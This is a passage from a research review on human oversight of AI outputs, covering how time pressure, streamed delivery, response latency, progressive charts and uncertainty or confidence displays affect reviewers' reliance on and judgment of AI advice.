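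In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 Belgian military cadets and officers to play drone operators. They had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. The researchers expected the shorter limit to increase overreliance, but they do not report how often people followed wrong advice, and the only effect they report on attack decisions is that of the scenario. People did feel less responsible under the shorter limit. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4, a small but reliable drop. The presence of the AI lowered the average more, from 75.2 to 69.1. Feeling less responsible might make people less careful, but the experiment does not show that it did.

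Salatino and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024) in which people accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. Participants detected fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds instead of 25, which supports the finding from the puzzles.

In Rieger and Manzey's 2022 experiment, people inspected X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds. Salatino and colleagues stress that the shorter limit hurt performance with or without an automated aid, and that people agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. Rosbach and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people rely on a system less when time is short. Both accounts can be true, because people can accept many wrong recommendations at both time limits and still follow the aid less at the shorter one.

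### What a hurried reviewer does differently

A hurried reviewer may gather less evidence, require less evidence before deciding, or give the AI's answer more weight. She may also ignore the AI, which would reduce overreliance but make her miss good advice. Counts of accepted errors don't distinguish between these possibilities, so the useful experiments also record what people looked at or their initial judgments.

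Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, recorded where 45 novices looked as they searched X-ray images for guns and knives by moving a small window across each image with the mouse. They had five or ten seconds, and in half the trials an aid that was right 85% of the time gave a verdict on the bag. Accuracy was 90.4% with ten seconds and 83.7% with five.

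When a bag held no weapon, people with five seconds uncovered less of the image before declaring it safe than people with ten seconds did. When a bag held a weapon, they uncovered about as much, but faster, and missed more weapons. In terms of the drift-diffusion model, time pressure seems to have made them stop with less evidence when there was no weapon and take in poorer evidence when there was one. They also concentrated on likely places. Most weapons appeared in one quarter of the image, and people with five seconds were 4.8 points less accurate when a weapon was elsewhere. People with ten seconds showed no such difference. A reviewer who skims a long script for the usual dangerous commands is probably also more likely to miss an unusual one.

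The time limit made people worse at telling threats from harmless objects in luggage, and it also made them need more evidence before calling something a threat. In a reviewer of AI outputs, the same shift would mean approving more readily. However, the experiment counted an unanswered trial as calling the bag safe, so part of this shift may come from people running out of time.

The puzzle experiments suggest that people also settle for less than they could get. With the advice on screen from the start, participants took 41 seconds on average when the timer allowed 60. In the first experiment, they stayed fast after the timers were removed. They may have lowered their standards or learned a quicker method, and Swaroop and colleagues say that explaining this would require further work.

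Evidence that hurried people give the AI more weight is harder to find. The luggage screeners did not rely on their aid more with five seconds than with ten. That was reasonable, since they were right 88% of the time without it and the aid was right only 85% of the time. The face matchers and puzzle solvers, by contrast, had an AI that was more accurate than they were. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found that people doing a shape-sorting task sought automated help more often on difficult trials and that the help influenced them more. A short deadline may have the same effect by making a task harder.

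In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time people had for a first answer from the time they had to reconsider it after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of time for the first answer depended on the task. People tended to keep their first answers, but they were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to reconsider. A short deadline for reconsidering can therefore make people ignore an AI that would have corrected them.

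Experiments on time pressure seem to disagree, which may be because changing an answer takes time, so hurry favours whichever answer is already there. People stay closer to the AI's answer when they see it first, as in the pathology experiment and the advice-first puzzles, and closer to their own when they give it first and have little time to revise it. The face matchers had little time to look but unlimited time to revise, and they switched more. If this explanation is right, an agent's permission prompt is risky for a hurried developer, because she sees the agent's command before thinking of one herself. However, nobody designed these experiments as a joint test of the explanation, and it fits the answer-first puzzles less well, since overreliance seemed to rise slightly there too.

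If time pressure keeps people close to the AI's answer, more time should let them move away from it. Rastogi and colleagues tested this in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) by adjusting how much time people had according to the AI's confidence. They expected extra time to help when the person knew something the AI did not. Swaroop and colleagues report that more time did bring people's decisions closer to their own knowledge.

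### Pressure from money instead of the clock

Reviewers also feel pressure from the consequences of mistakes, which affects them differently from time pressure. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 crowd workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers answered, saw an AI's opinion and could then revise their answer. For some reviews, they earned 50 cents for each correct answer. For others, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. For the rest, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

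The threat of losing money made people take 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer to consider the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The time limit made them less accurate. They took about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 without a limit, so most of the rush was unnecessary. One participant said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

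Haduong and Smith also measured how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong, and how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Both rates fell under time pressure for people who saw explanations of the AI's opinion, but pressure did not significantly predict either rate in their statistical models. The evidence that pressure lowered accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made people worse at choosing when to trust the AI.

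Higher stakes did not improve accuracy in this experiment, but that may not hold for other tasks. People can identify fake hotel reviews only about 55% of the time, so a worker who reads a review more carefully may find nothing useful, whereas a nurse who takes longer over a chart can find a new laboratory result. Losing 80 cents is also a poor stand-in for harming a patient. The experiment does show that a reviewer can feel pressure without hurrying.

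### Do long series of trials create the overreliance?

All these experiments put people through many similar cases in a row, and that repetition could itself teach them to follow the AI. Ten of Haduong and Smith's participants said they relied on the AI more after its first few opinions matched their own. Some researchers deliberately let trust build up. In the puzzles, the AI's first two recommendations were always the best. In the luggage experiment, the aid raised no false alarm in the first ten trials of a block and missed no weapon until trial 56 of 60.

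| Experiment | Time limit | AI-assisted decisions per person | Faulty advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | 60 seconds or none | about 16 without timers, 29 with | 40% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 seconds or none | 20 | about half, to varying degrees |
| Hua and colleagues | 2, 5 or 10 seconds to look | 78 | 8% |
| Rieger and colleagues | 5 or 10 seconds | 120 | 15% |
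| Haduong and Smith | 30 seconds or none | 24 | 50% |

A long series of cases may raise overreliance, but it cannot by itself explain a difference between hurried and unhurried people if everyone sees the same number. The second puzzle experiment instead fixed the session at 20 minutes. At 41 seconds per puzzle, people with timers would have seen about 29 recommendations, compared with 16 for people who took 76 seconds. Some of the 18-point rise in overreliance could come from those extra recommendations. Individual differences were stable between the two halves, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because everyone's overreliance could have risen while their ranking stayed the same. Comparing only the first 15 puzzles in each group would show how much the extra ones mattered.

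In the pathology, face-matching and hotel-review experiments, people reviewed equal numbers of cases under each time condition. They still agreed with the AI more or were less accurate under time pressure, so the length of the series can't fully explain these effects. But none of the three experiments found a statistically reliable rise in accepted errors. Apart from the vehicle experiment, the best evidence for that rise comes from the design most open to the objection about series length.

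A long series of cases is realistic for some reviewers, such as nurses who share thousands of alerts a year and developers who answer dozens of prompts a day, because they also learn from experience how far to trust the system. The results apply less well to an administrator who asks a chatbot one question. Most of these experiments may also understate overreliance in routine work, because a reviewer whose system is wrong 1% of the time has far more chance to grow trusting than a participant who meets a fault in every second or third case.

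As Rosbach and colleagues point out, the countdown is less realistic because pathologists face a queue of specimens instead. A reviewer with a queue can spend ten seconds on an easy case and five minutes on a doubtful one. A fixed countdown for every case removes much of that choice, so these experiments cannot show whether hurried reviewers save their time for the cases that need it.

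## Does watching an answer appear make people think better of it?

People comparing chatbots seem to prefer an answer that streams in over the same answer shown all at once. Streaming the text more slowly adds no clear benefit. Delivery can change how good an answer seems without changing its words, which matters because a hurried reviewer often has little else to go on.

### Why chatbots stream

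A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Andes* (2024), a paper on running text-streaming services, divides the user's time into a wait for the first token and a reading phase. Without streaming, the wait could last tens of seconds. In the reading phase, text that arrives more slowly than people read annoys them, but sending it faster than they read doesn't help.

Many answers stream faster than people can read. *Streaming, Fast and Slow* (2025) puts the speed of OpenAI's GPT-4o at about 45 words per second. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025) puts good readers at 200 to 400 words per minute. At these speeds, a 300-word answer is complete in about 7 seconds but takes at least 45 seconds to read. The administrator who deleted her logs could have seen the warning by waiting a few seconds before running the command.

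### The same text, streamed or shown at once

On compar:IA, a French government site, visitors compare two anonymous chatbot answers and can vote for one or declare a tie. In March 2026, the developers began storing answers to save money. When someone repeated a recent prompt, the site randomly either showed a fresh answer, which appeared as the model wrote it, or replayed a stored answer from the same model. The developers meant to replay stored answers in about fifteen pieces with short pauses between them, but a server flaw shortened the pauses. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer.

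This accident gave Chen and colleagues a natural experiment. Delivery is usually hard to separate from content, because difficult questions get long answers and long answers take longer to appear. Here, which visitors saw a replay was random. Among answers to the same prompt, replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 17 to 34), based on the 1,005 votes that picked a winner. The site's designers had expected faster answers to do better, if anything.

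A fresh answer and a replay can still differ in wording, so Chen and colleagues also looked at 265 stored texts that had each received decisive votes both when first streamed and when replayed. These texts won 57% of votes when streamed and 29% when shown at once, which is the gap mentioned earlier. Differences between texts cannot explain it, because the facts, mistakes and formatting were identical. However, not every appearance was randomly assigned, since the first showing of a text always had to be fresh. For the 44 texts whose appearances were all randomly assigned, the gap was again 28 points, but with a margin of error of about 18 points.

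Voters could attach labels to explain their choice. A replayed text was 23 points less likely than the same text streamed to be labelled "complete", 12 points more likely to be labelled "superficial" and 7 points more likely to be labelled "incorrect". These figures are relative to the labels on the competing answer. Voters chose labels along with their vote, so some may have been justifying a preference they already had.

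The effect looks smaller when measured across everyone who saw the answers, because most of them did not vote. Replaying an answer reduced the share of conversations it won from about 11.2% to 9.7% and raised the share it lost from 11.0% to 13.3%. Replaying did not detectably change how many people voted.

### What else could explain the gap

A replayed answer usually appeared beside a fresh one that was still being written, and this contrast may have made it look worse. Visitors could also give a thumbs-up to individual answers, and these ratings help separate the effect of contrast from the effect of replay itself. When both answers were fresh, each got a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replayed answer beside a fresh one and 1.4 points lower for a replayed answer beside another replayed one. Contrast seems to account for only part of the penalty.

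Familiarity is another possible explanation. The site had already shown every replayed text to someone, typically about an hour earlier. Schools use compar:IA and teachers assign prompts, so a student might recognise an answer from her own earlier attempt or a classmate's screen and think less of it. Comparing identical texts does not rule this out, because the replay always came second.

The ten most common prompts also accounted for 62% of the answers that the site could have replayed. Many of these prompts were short questions, such as what the capital of France is, that two models will answer in much the same way. The way an answer is delivered may matter more when the answers themselves differ so little. But the penalty was no smaller for long answers. It was 48 points when the answers averaged over 1,500 characters and 19 points when they averaged under 300.

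Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for why watching an answer appear could make people think better of it. It may suggest that more work went into the answer, or make the text easier to follow. The larger penalty for long answers fits the second explanation slightly better, since a one-line answer is easy to read however it appears, but a test of the trend across all lengths was inconclusive. They propose an experiment in which some people see a text unfold at a readable pace and others see most of the same text arrive in a final burst. Half the readers would be told that software sets the pace regardless of the model's work. If those readers don't favour the streamed version, the effect probably comes from assumptions about effort.

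### Slower streaming

If watching an answer being written makes it look better, writing it more slowly might make it look better still. Chen and colleagues examined 324,029 conversations in which both answers streamed. A busy server slows an answer without making the question harder, so to separate delay from content, they used days when a model was running slowly for other visitors, adjusting for the length of the answers.

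Doubling the time an answer took had no detectable benefit. It changed the answer's chance of winning by somewhere between −5.4 and +1.4 points, which rules out a large gain but not a moderate loss. The method assumes that congestion affects visitors only through waiting time. This may not be quite true, because answers contained slightly less reasoning text on busy days, and an overloaded server can also slow the rest of the site.

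Doubling the wait lowered the chance that someone asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Most of this drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, people were 3.6 points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth. This effect can't be seen in votes when both answers are slow, because the delay doesn't favour either one.

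Chen and colleagues found the same general pattern in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a public collection. But their congestion estimate came mainly from older GPT-3.5 models, and they found no clear effect for GPT-4-class models. People may also stop asking questions because they have what they need. Still, a follow-up question is an easy way to check a doubtful claim, so long waits may discourage some checking.

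### A pause before the first word

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* that a pause before an answer improved people's impressions of it. They asked 240 people to do writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o. The first word of each answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest streamed at the same speed for everyone. Average ratings for thoughtfulness were 5.76 out of 7 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

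People also rated the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2, but that evidence is weaker. Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings of quality, and with that many tests, a p-value of 0.028 could easily arise by chance. Trust did not differ reliably, nor did the number of prompts people sent or how often they copied text.

The researchers also excluded 63 people whose typical wait ran more than 20% over the intended time. This rule allowed an overrun of 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group but 4 seconds in the 20-second group, so it probably removed more people from the 2-second group. If people with slow connections differ from others, the groups were no longer quite comparable.

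This result is compatible with the congestion study. Tan and colleagues varied the wait before the first word, while congestion lengthened the whole process, which typically already took about 20 seconds. Lengthening that first wait from 9 to 20 seconds did not raise the ratings either, so any benefit may come from the first few seconds. Tan's participants also judged one assistant after using it for three tasks, whereas compar:IA visitors compared two answers directly.

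Yin, one of the researchers, told Washington Square News (2026) that the participants were not under time pressure. A nurse or developer who is falling behind may see a 9-second pause as a nuisance rather than a sign of careful thought. Tan warned in the same article that designers could make a model seem more powerful than it is by slowing it down.

### Display speed

Zhou and colleagues tested the speed at which the text itself appears. They asked 297 people to imagine writing with an AI tool that continued a passage for them. Each person saw ten fixed passages, each randomly assigned one of five display styles. The researchers expected style not to affect perceived quality. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −2 to 2.

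| Display | Words per minute | Comfort | Quality | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 160 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Medium | 600 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Fast | 6,000 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Backwards | 600 | −0.10 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Random order | 600 | −0.31 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

People rated the medium speed, which is somewhat faster than most people read, highest for comfort and quality. Trust did not differ reliably among the three speeds that displayed text in the normal order. Some participants judged the content by how it was delivered. One said the slow version gave the illusion that the computer was using more power, which led to "an assumption of an accurate response".

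The fast display is the most similar to a replay on compar:IA, since it finishes a 100-word passage in a second. Its quality rating was 0.14 points below the medium display's, a tiny gap compared with the difference between 57% and 29% of votes. The two results are compatible, because a slight preference can decide the vote when two answers seem about equally good. Participants in the rating experiment also saw one passage at a time, so no second answer was appearing beside it.

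How much text appears at once may matter as well as the speed. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Jin and Gong (2026), *"Word-by-Word" or "Line-by-Line" presentation?*, in which people accepted AI answers more readily when the text appeared word by word instead of line by line. Jin and Gong attribute this to greater immersion. The advantage was smaller when people needed to understand the content, as reviewers do, so the effect may be weaker on reviewers than on casual users.

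### Visible effort and slow algorithms

*The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) reports five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. People who watched a display of the work while they waited, such as a list of the airlines the site was searching, valued the service more than did people who got identical results instantly. Buell and Norton found that apparent effort made people feel they owed the service something in return.

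Waiting alone did not produce this benefit. Chen and colleagues note that the display helped at every wait from 10 to 60 seconds, but people tended to value the service less as the wait grew. The number of sites actually searched made no difference. People might similarly think better of a coding agent that lists the files it is reading, whether or not it is reading the right ones.

Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, seem to find the opposite. Across seven studies with 1,928 people, participants judged slow predictions from algorithms less accurate than fast ones, but trusted human forecasters' slow predictions more. In the first two studies, for example, people read that a forecast of a student's success or a product's sales had come "immediately" or "after a long pause". The effects for algorithms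 were small, at 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, but participants who were paid according to their results on sports predictions were also more willing to rely on an algorithm's fast predictions.

Efendić and colleagues explain the difference by how hard people think the task is. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort from both people and algorithms. But they thought prediction was hard for people and easy for algorithms, so they took effort as a sign of quality only when a person made the prediction. The researchers reasoned that slowness could make people think better of an algorithm on tasks they consider hard for it. The writing and advice tasks that Tan and colleagues used may be of that kind.

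Differences in design can therefore explain most of the apparent conflict. Participants who read about a slow forecast saw no work being done and thought the task was easy. Visitors to compar:IA and the simulated websites saw something happening, and in both settings extra time added nothing more. But nobody has varied visible work, delay and task difficulty in a single experiment. The compar:IA results are also only a weak test of whether difficulty matters. Naming the capital of France is presumably easy for a chatbot, so people should give it little credit for visible effort there, but the 19-point penalty for short answers has a margin of error of about 20 points.

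### Perceived quality and caught errors

All these experiments measured preferences, impressions or willingness to accept an answer, not whether a reviewer would catch a mistake. The "incorrect" label on compar:IA comes closest, but Chen and colleagues did not establish which answers were wrong. It is therefore unclear whether the extra "incorrect" labels on a replayed text were false alarms or the people who watched it stream were too lenient.

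Streaming could make every answer seem better to a reviewer, so that she halts fewer sound answers but misses more faults. Or it could help her follow the text and so tell sound answers from faulty ones more reliably. People might prefer the streamed version in both cases, so votes alone cannot show which effect streaming has.

Zhou and colleagues describe an older reading comprehension test by Tombaugh and colleagues that offers some indirect evidence. People understood text better when it appeared at 30 characters per second (about 300 words per minute) than at 15 or 960. They did no better at 30 than at 120. A very fast display may therefore make errors harder to find, but readers can understand a false sentence and still believe it.

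Chen and colleagues suggest a more direct test. Researchers would show readers answers of known accuracy, vary how the text appears, and ask how likely a specific claim is to be correct before asking for an overall opinion. The test would also need a deadline to apply to staged review.

The compar:IA votes also don't show whether watching a model reason helps people find errors. The penalty for replays appeared whether or not the pair included a reasoning model, although the estimate for pairs with one was imprecise. Replays displayed any stored reasoning all at once, so the effect of watching the reasoning unfold can't be separated from the effect of watching the answer.

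## How well do people decide from partial results, and do uncertainty displays help?

Streaming can make an answer look better without changing its wording. A chart drawn from partial data, however, may still change, so the viewer has to judge whether it is good enough to act on. People do this fairly well when the data so far are a random sample. In experiments, they stopped early and were right about nine times in ten, but they did much worse when the early data were misleading. Uncertainty displays often improve decisions, though an AI's statement of confidence helps only if the reviewer knows how much to trust it.

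### How a progressive chart works

Suppose a manager wants to know which of five spare parts sold least, and adding up all the sales records takes two minutes. An ordinary program shows nothing until it finishes. Progressive visualization charts an estimate of the totals from the first records within a second or so and updates it as more arrive, so the manager can stop once she has seen enough.

Designers build charts that show partial results because people dislike waiting. *ParcoursVis* (Assor, Sereno and Fekete, 2026) cites research in which users' attention declined once a delay passed half a second. After five to ten seconds, people tended to lose focus or abandon the task. The paper's program shows the treatment histories of millions of patients in a chart that updates about once a second.

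If records arrive in random order, the 95% margin of error for an average is roughly 1.96 × (s/√n) × √(1 − n/N), where s is the standard deviation of the records, n is the number read so far and N is the total. With 100,000 records and a standard deviation of 20, the margin is ±1.2 after 1,000 records, ±0.6 after 4,000 and ±0.3 after 18,000. Four times as much data halves the error, so most of the improvement comes early.

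The formula fails if the records aren't read in random order. Databases often store similar records together, so a program that reads them in stored order may reach one region's sales long before another's. Its early chart can then show a clear pattern that the full data don't contain.

### Stopping early

Patil, Richer and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Early Decision Making with Progressive Bar Charts*, had people compare averages in bar charts that redrew every second. They tested four designs on three realistic data distributions: the latest bars alone, bars with 95% confidence intervals, bars with fading copies of their recent versions, and bars with both. People answered correctly 92% of the time after seeing only 18% of the data, whatever the design. Fading copies alone worked about as well as intervals alone, and participants' comments favoured the designs with fading copies.

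The plain bars may have done so well because a bar that still jumps at every redraw already shows that its value is uncertain. Designers who smooth out that movement could remove a useful warning. ParcoursVis, for example, keeps the items in its chart in the same order until the difference in their sizes passes a threshold. This makes the chart easier to read, and Assor and colleagues want users not to notice that the results are progressive. But a person who might act on the first version would be better off noticing that the results are still changing.

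Whether 92% accuracy is good enough depends on how serious an error is. Waiting for the other 82% of the data could at best have corrected the remaining 8% of answers, so if a wrong answer loses 10 units, the wait is worth at most 0.8 units per question.

In *Impact of Cognitive Biases on Progressive Visualization*, Procopio, Mosca and colleagues asked crowd workers questions about bar charts, such as how many units of part D a company sold or which part sold least. Each bar's length showed a 95% confidence interval, and its colour darkened as the estimate became more accurate. The chart took 120 seconds to come within 1% error. Workers pressed a stop button when they felt ready to answer, and earned a base payment plus 25 cents for each correct answer.

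No worker waited the full two minutes. They answered after an average of 13.9 seconds, and answers about the largest or smallest bar were wrong 9.8% of the time. Waiting another 106 seconds to remove a 10% chance of error would have earned a worker about 2.5 cents, or 85 cents an hour, so by that calculation most of these early answers were not premature.

### Fluctuation, false patterns and steering

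Procopio and colleagues ran four experiments, each testing a different way a progressive chart might mislead people. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

| What the experiment examined | People analysed | Time | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuating values and intervals | 352 | Slower only when finding the smallest bar | No detectable change | No detectable change |
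| A false pattern lasting five seconds | 216 | Slower only when finding the smallest bar | Lower on all three tasks | Lower on two of three tasks |
| Steering the computation | 33 | Longer for those who steered | No clear difference | 3.2 with steering, 3.1 without |
| A hint from last year's data | 133 | About 23 seconds with steering, 10 without | 90% to 94% | 3.1 to 3.4 |

In the first experiment, the values jumped by up to 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% above or below the true value, and the intervals fluctuated by similar amounts. People took about 10 seconds in every condition. The researchers suspect that people averaged the bar's position by eye and largely ignored the interval.

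That strategy worked partly because the researchers had each redraw move a bar to a new value around its true height. If those values were spread evenly over a ±20% range, a single reading would be off by 10% on average, but the average of ten readings would be off by only about 3%. In a real progressive chart, each redraw includes all the earlier data, so averaging the redraws is less accurate than reading the last one. With ten equal batches from a very large database, the typical error is 31% larger. The experiment therefore probably makes fluctuation look easier to handle than it is.

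It also shows why confidence is a poor guide to when someone has looked long enough. People who took longer were more accurate on all three kinds of question, but they were less confident on the questions that required adding two bars. Procopio and colleagues suggest that being unsure makes people take longer, rather than the reverse.

False patterns did far more harm, with error rates reaching 40% to 50% in some cases. The chart showed a misleading arrangement of bars for five seconds, starting at 0, 5, 10 or 15 seconds, while a comparison group saw no false pattern. The harm was greater when the pattern appeared at 5 to 10 seconds than at 10 to 15, and it tapered off after that. Procopio and colleagues describe this as a danger both of early patterns and of patterns near the moment of decision. Both descriptions fit because average answer times were between 10 and 20 seconds, so a pattern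 at 5 to 10 seconds came early in the computation but late in many people's deliberations.

Later patterns had a weaker effect, but they may still mislead people who see them. The effect may be weaker because some people had answered before the patterns appeared. Procopio and colleagues doubt this explanation because the average person was still watching at 10 seconds. However, the standard deviation of answer times across their experiments was 15.4 seconds, larger than the average, which suggests that a few slow people raised the average and many finished much sooner. Comparing only people who saw each pattern would help show whether later patterns are less misleading or were just seen by fewer people, though people who watch for longer may differ in other ways.

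False patterns also lowered confidence on two of the three tasks, so some participants apparently noticed that something was wrong. A reviewer who feels less sure after an output changes sharply may have good reason to check it again.

The evidence on steering is weaker. People could speed up the sampling for some bars and slow or stop it for others. Those who used these controls took longer, were slightly more confident (by 0.1 points) and were no more accurate overall. But people chose whether to steer, so those who did may already have differed from the others. The confidence test also treated 198 answers from 33 people as independent, which makes the difference in confidence look more certain than it is. Confidence also rose as people worked through the questions, whether or not they steered.

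The last experiment tested whether a hint would bias the search. A typical question was "Part A was sold the fewest in 2017. Did it in 2018?" People steered towards only the hinted part or group in just 6% of trials. They were right 90% of the time in those trials, about the same as when they didn't use the controls. Answers were correct 87.5% of the time when the hint matched the truth and 93.2% when it didn't, the reverse of what a strong bias towards the hint would produce. However, these people were reading a chart that contained the answer. A reviewer who gets an AI's recommendation about a difficult case may have less information to correct it with.

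### Why high accuracy and false patterns can coexist

Patil and colleagues found that people were right about nine times in ten on ordinary charts, and so did Procopio and colleagues. The 40% to 50% error rates come from an experiment that deliberately showed a misleading pattern. These results are consistent because the error rate of early stopping depends on the pattern people see. How often misleading patterns arise in practice depends mainly on how a system samples its data and how close the true values are.

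An average error rate can hide the effect of occasional misleading charts. Suppose people misjudge 8% of ordinary charts but 45% of those with a false pattern, and one chart in twenty has such a pattern. The overall error rate is then 9.9%, only slightly above 8%, although the misleading charts account for nearly a quarter of all errors. An organisation that tested early decisions only on typical cases would conclude that they were safe. Stopping at the first redraw that looks clear makes the problem worse, as repeated looks at the data do in a medical trial, because each look is another chance to mistake noise for a real pattern.

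One remedy is to let people act early but keep checking. In a doctoral dissertation, Jo proposes safeguards that a viewer can attach to a finding that still needs verification. For example, a manager who decides that part C sold least could ask for a warning if later data contradict that finding. Jo's prototype offers seven kinds of safeguard, and people in a user study successfully created them. This approach suits reversible decisions, such as a provisional order, better than irreversible ones.

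### Intervals, dots and animated samples

An uncertainty display has to show how wrong an estimate may be, but intervals often do this badly. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which professors, physicians and other professionals misunderstood how the error bars of 95% confidence intervals relate to statistical significance.

Uncertainty displays can mislead people, partly because similar-looking intervals measure different things. Suppose 400 patients take 10 days to recover on average, with a standard deviation of 5 days. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 9.5 to 10.5 days, while the 95% prediction interval for a single new patient runs from about 0 to 20 days. In experiments about treatments, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) found that people who saw confidence intervals were willing to pay more for a treatment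 and overestimated its effect compared with people who saw prediction intervals. A nurse deciding about one patient needs a prediction interval, because a hospital can know a model's average error precisely and still know little about that patient's case.

A quantile dotplot shows the range of possible outcomes as a small number of equally likely dots. If a bus app draws 20 dots along a time axis, each stands for a 5% chance. If two dots lie before 8:05, the bus has a 10% chance of leaving before then, so a passenger willing to miss one bus in ten can arrive as late as 8:05. Fernandes and colleagues tested displays of this kind in 2018. Procopio and colleagues report that dotplots with few dots, and plots of cumulative probability, helped people make transit decisions in real time. According to Padilla and colleagues, research on risky decisions has also found that dotplots do better than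 intervals, smooth probability curves and written descriptions.

Dots may help because people find counts easier than probabilities. Padilla and colleagues describe a study in which gynaecologists were told that 1% of women have breast cancer, that a mammogram detects 90% of cases and that 9% of healthy women test positive. When asked how likely it was that a woman who tested positive had cancer, 790 of 1,000 gynaecologists answered incorrectly. In counts, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer and 9 of them test positive, as do 89 of the 990 healthy women. So 9 of the 98 women who test positive, or about 9%, have cancer. After training in converting the probabilities to counts, 870 of the 1,000 gynaecologists answered correctly, though the training itself may explain some of the improvement.

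Another method, the hypothetical outcome plot, animates possible outcomes one after another. *Experiment 1 Results*, from a study by Kale and colleagues, compares these animations with error bars when people judge which of two trends produced some data. People who saw the animations could correctly judge cases that were more ambiguous than those that people who saw error bars could. This fits the suggestion that people in the first progressive-chart experiment averaged the moving bars.

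Animation has a weakness under time pressure because the viewer has to keep watching. If an outcome has a 20% chance, a viewer who sees five independent frames has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of missing it. A dotplot shows it at once as four dots in 20. Animation's advantage for patient viewers may therefore disappear when they are rushed.

None of these results show that better displays make people faster. In Patil and colleagues' tests, people could answer accurately from 18% of the data whether or not the charts showed intervals. Before their main experiments, Procopio and colleagues had 26 people use two displays of the same intervals, ordinary error bars and the shaded bars described above. They found no significant difference in time, errors or satisfaction, though a test with so few people could easily have missed a modest difference.

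### A forecast with a confidence label

Intervals and dots show the uncertainty that a model can calculate, but not the chance that the model itself is poor, perhaps because it lacks data. Padilla and colleagues tested whether people can use both kinds of information when a forecast comes with a statement of the forecaster's confidence.

Ninety people managed a budget for protecting alpacas in Peru from cold nights. Blankets cost $1,000 a night, while withholding them on a night that dropped below freezing cost $6,000. A quantile dotplot with 20 dots showed the forecast low temperature. Blankets are worth buying when the chance of freezing exceeds 1,000/6,000, or 16.7%, so at least four dots must be at or below freezing. With the spread in this experiment, blankets stop being worth buying once the average forecast rises above 33.9°F.

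For the first 12 nights, people saw only the dots, and on average they took more risk than the budget justified. For the next 36, each forecast was also labeled high, medium or low confidence. People became more cautious as the stated confidence fell. When a forecast was labeled low confidence, they kept buying blankets at temperatures above the calculated 33.9°F.

Padilla and colleagues conclude that the labels generally improved decisions. The three labels appeared in random order, so the differences among them support the claim that people used them. The improvement over no label is less certain, because the nights without labels always came first and practice could have made people more careful. It is also unclear whether people were too cautious when confidence was low. The threshold was calculated as if the dots were accurate, but low confidence is a reason to think that the real range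 is wider. If the standard deviation were 3°F instead of 2°F, the right threshold would be 34.9°F.

People also differed a great deal in how they responded to the low-confidence label. Compared with their threshold when there was no label, 46 of the 90 moved it by at most 1°F, 19 by 1 to 2°F and 17 by more than 2°F. The other eight moved it the wrong way or gave responses too erratic or extreme to yield a sensible threshold. Two reviewers who see the same label on the same output can therefore make opposite decisions.

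A second experiment with another 90 people also varied the spread of the dots. People became more cautious when the dots were more spread out, as they should have. The labels had a smaller effect than before, perhaps because the spread was more noticeable. With the widest spread and no label, people still took too much risk. With the widest spread and a low-confidence label, 14.4% showed no temperature at which they switched, compared with 5.5% without a label. Some may have given up on the forecast when both kinds of uncertainty were high.

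People's decisions depended mainly on the dots, but the spread of the dots hardly affected how trustworthy they rated the forecasts. They rated high-confidence forecasts the most trustworthy and low-confidence ones the least. Surveys of reviewers' trust in an AI may therefore reveal little about how they use its estimates.

### Confidence scores and hedges in AI outputs

An AI can attach a similar label to its own work, such as "98% sure" or "this should be safe". Confidence scores are calibrated if outputs marked 90% are right 90% of the time, and likewise for other scores. Reviewers also need scores that tend to be lower for faulty outputs. If 10% of outputs are faulty, a system that marks every output "90%" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the reviewer find the faulty ones.

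In the earlier example, a tenth of outputs are faulty, approving a faulty one loses 100 units, and halting a sound one loses 10. The reviewer should therefore approve an output only if it is at least 90.9% likely to be sound. Suppose half the outputs have a 2% fault rate and the other half 18%. The table shows what good and bad scores are worth if she believes whatever score she sees and can't check further.

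| Scores on the two halves | What she does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | Halts everything | 9.0 |
| 98% and 82% (calibrated) | Approves the first half, halts the second | 5.1 |
| 99% and 95% (overconfident) | Approves everything | 10.0 |
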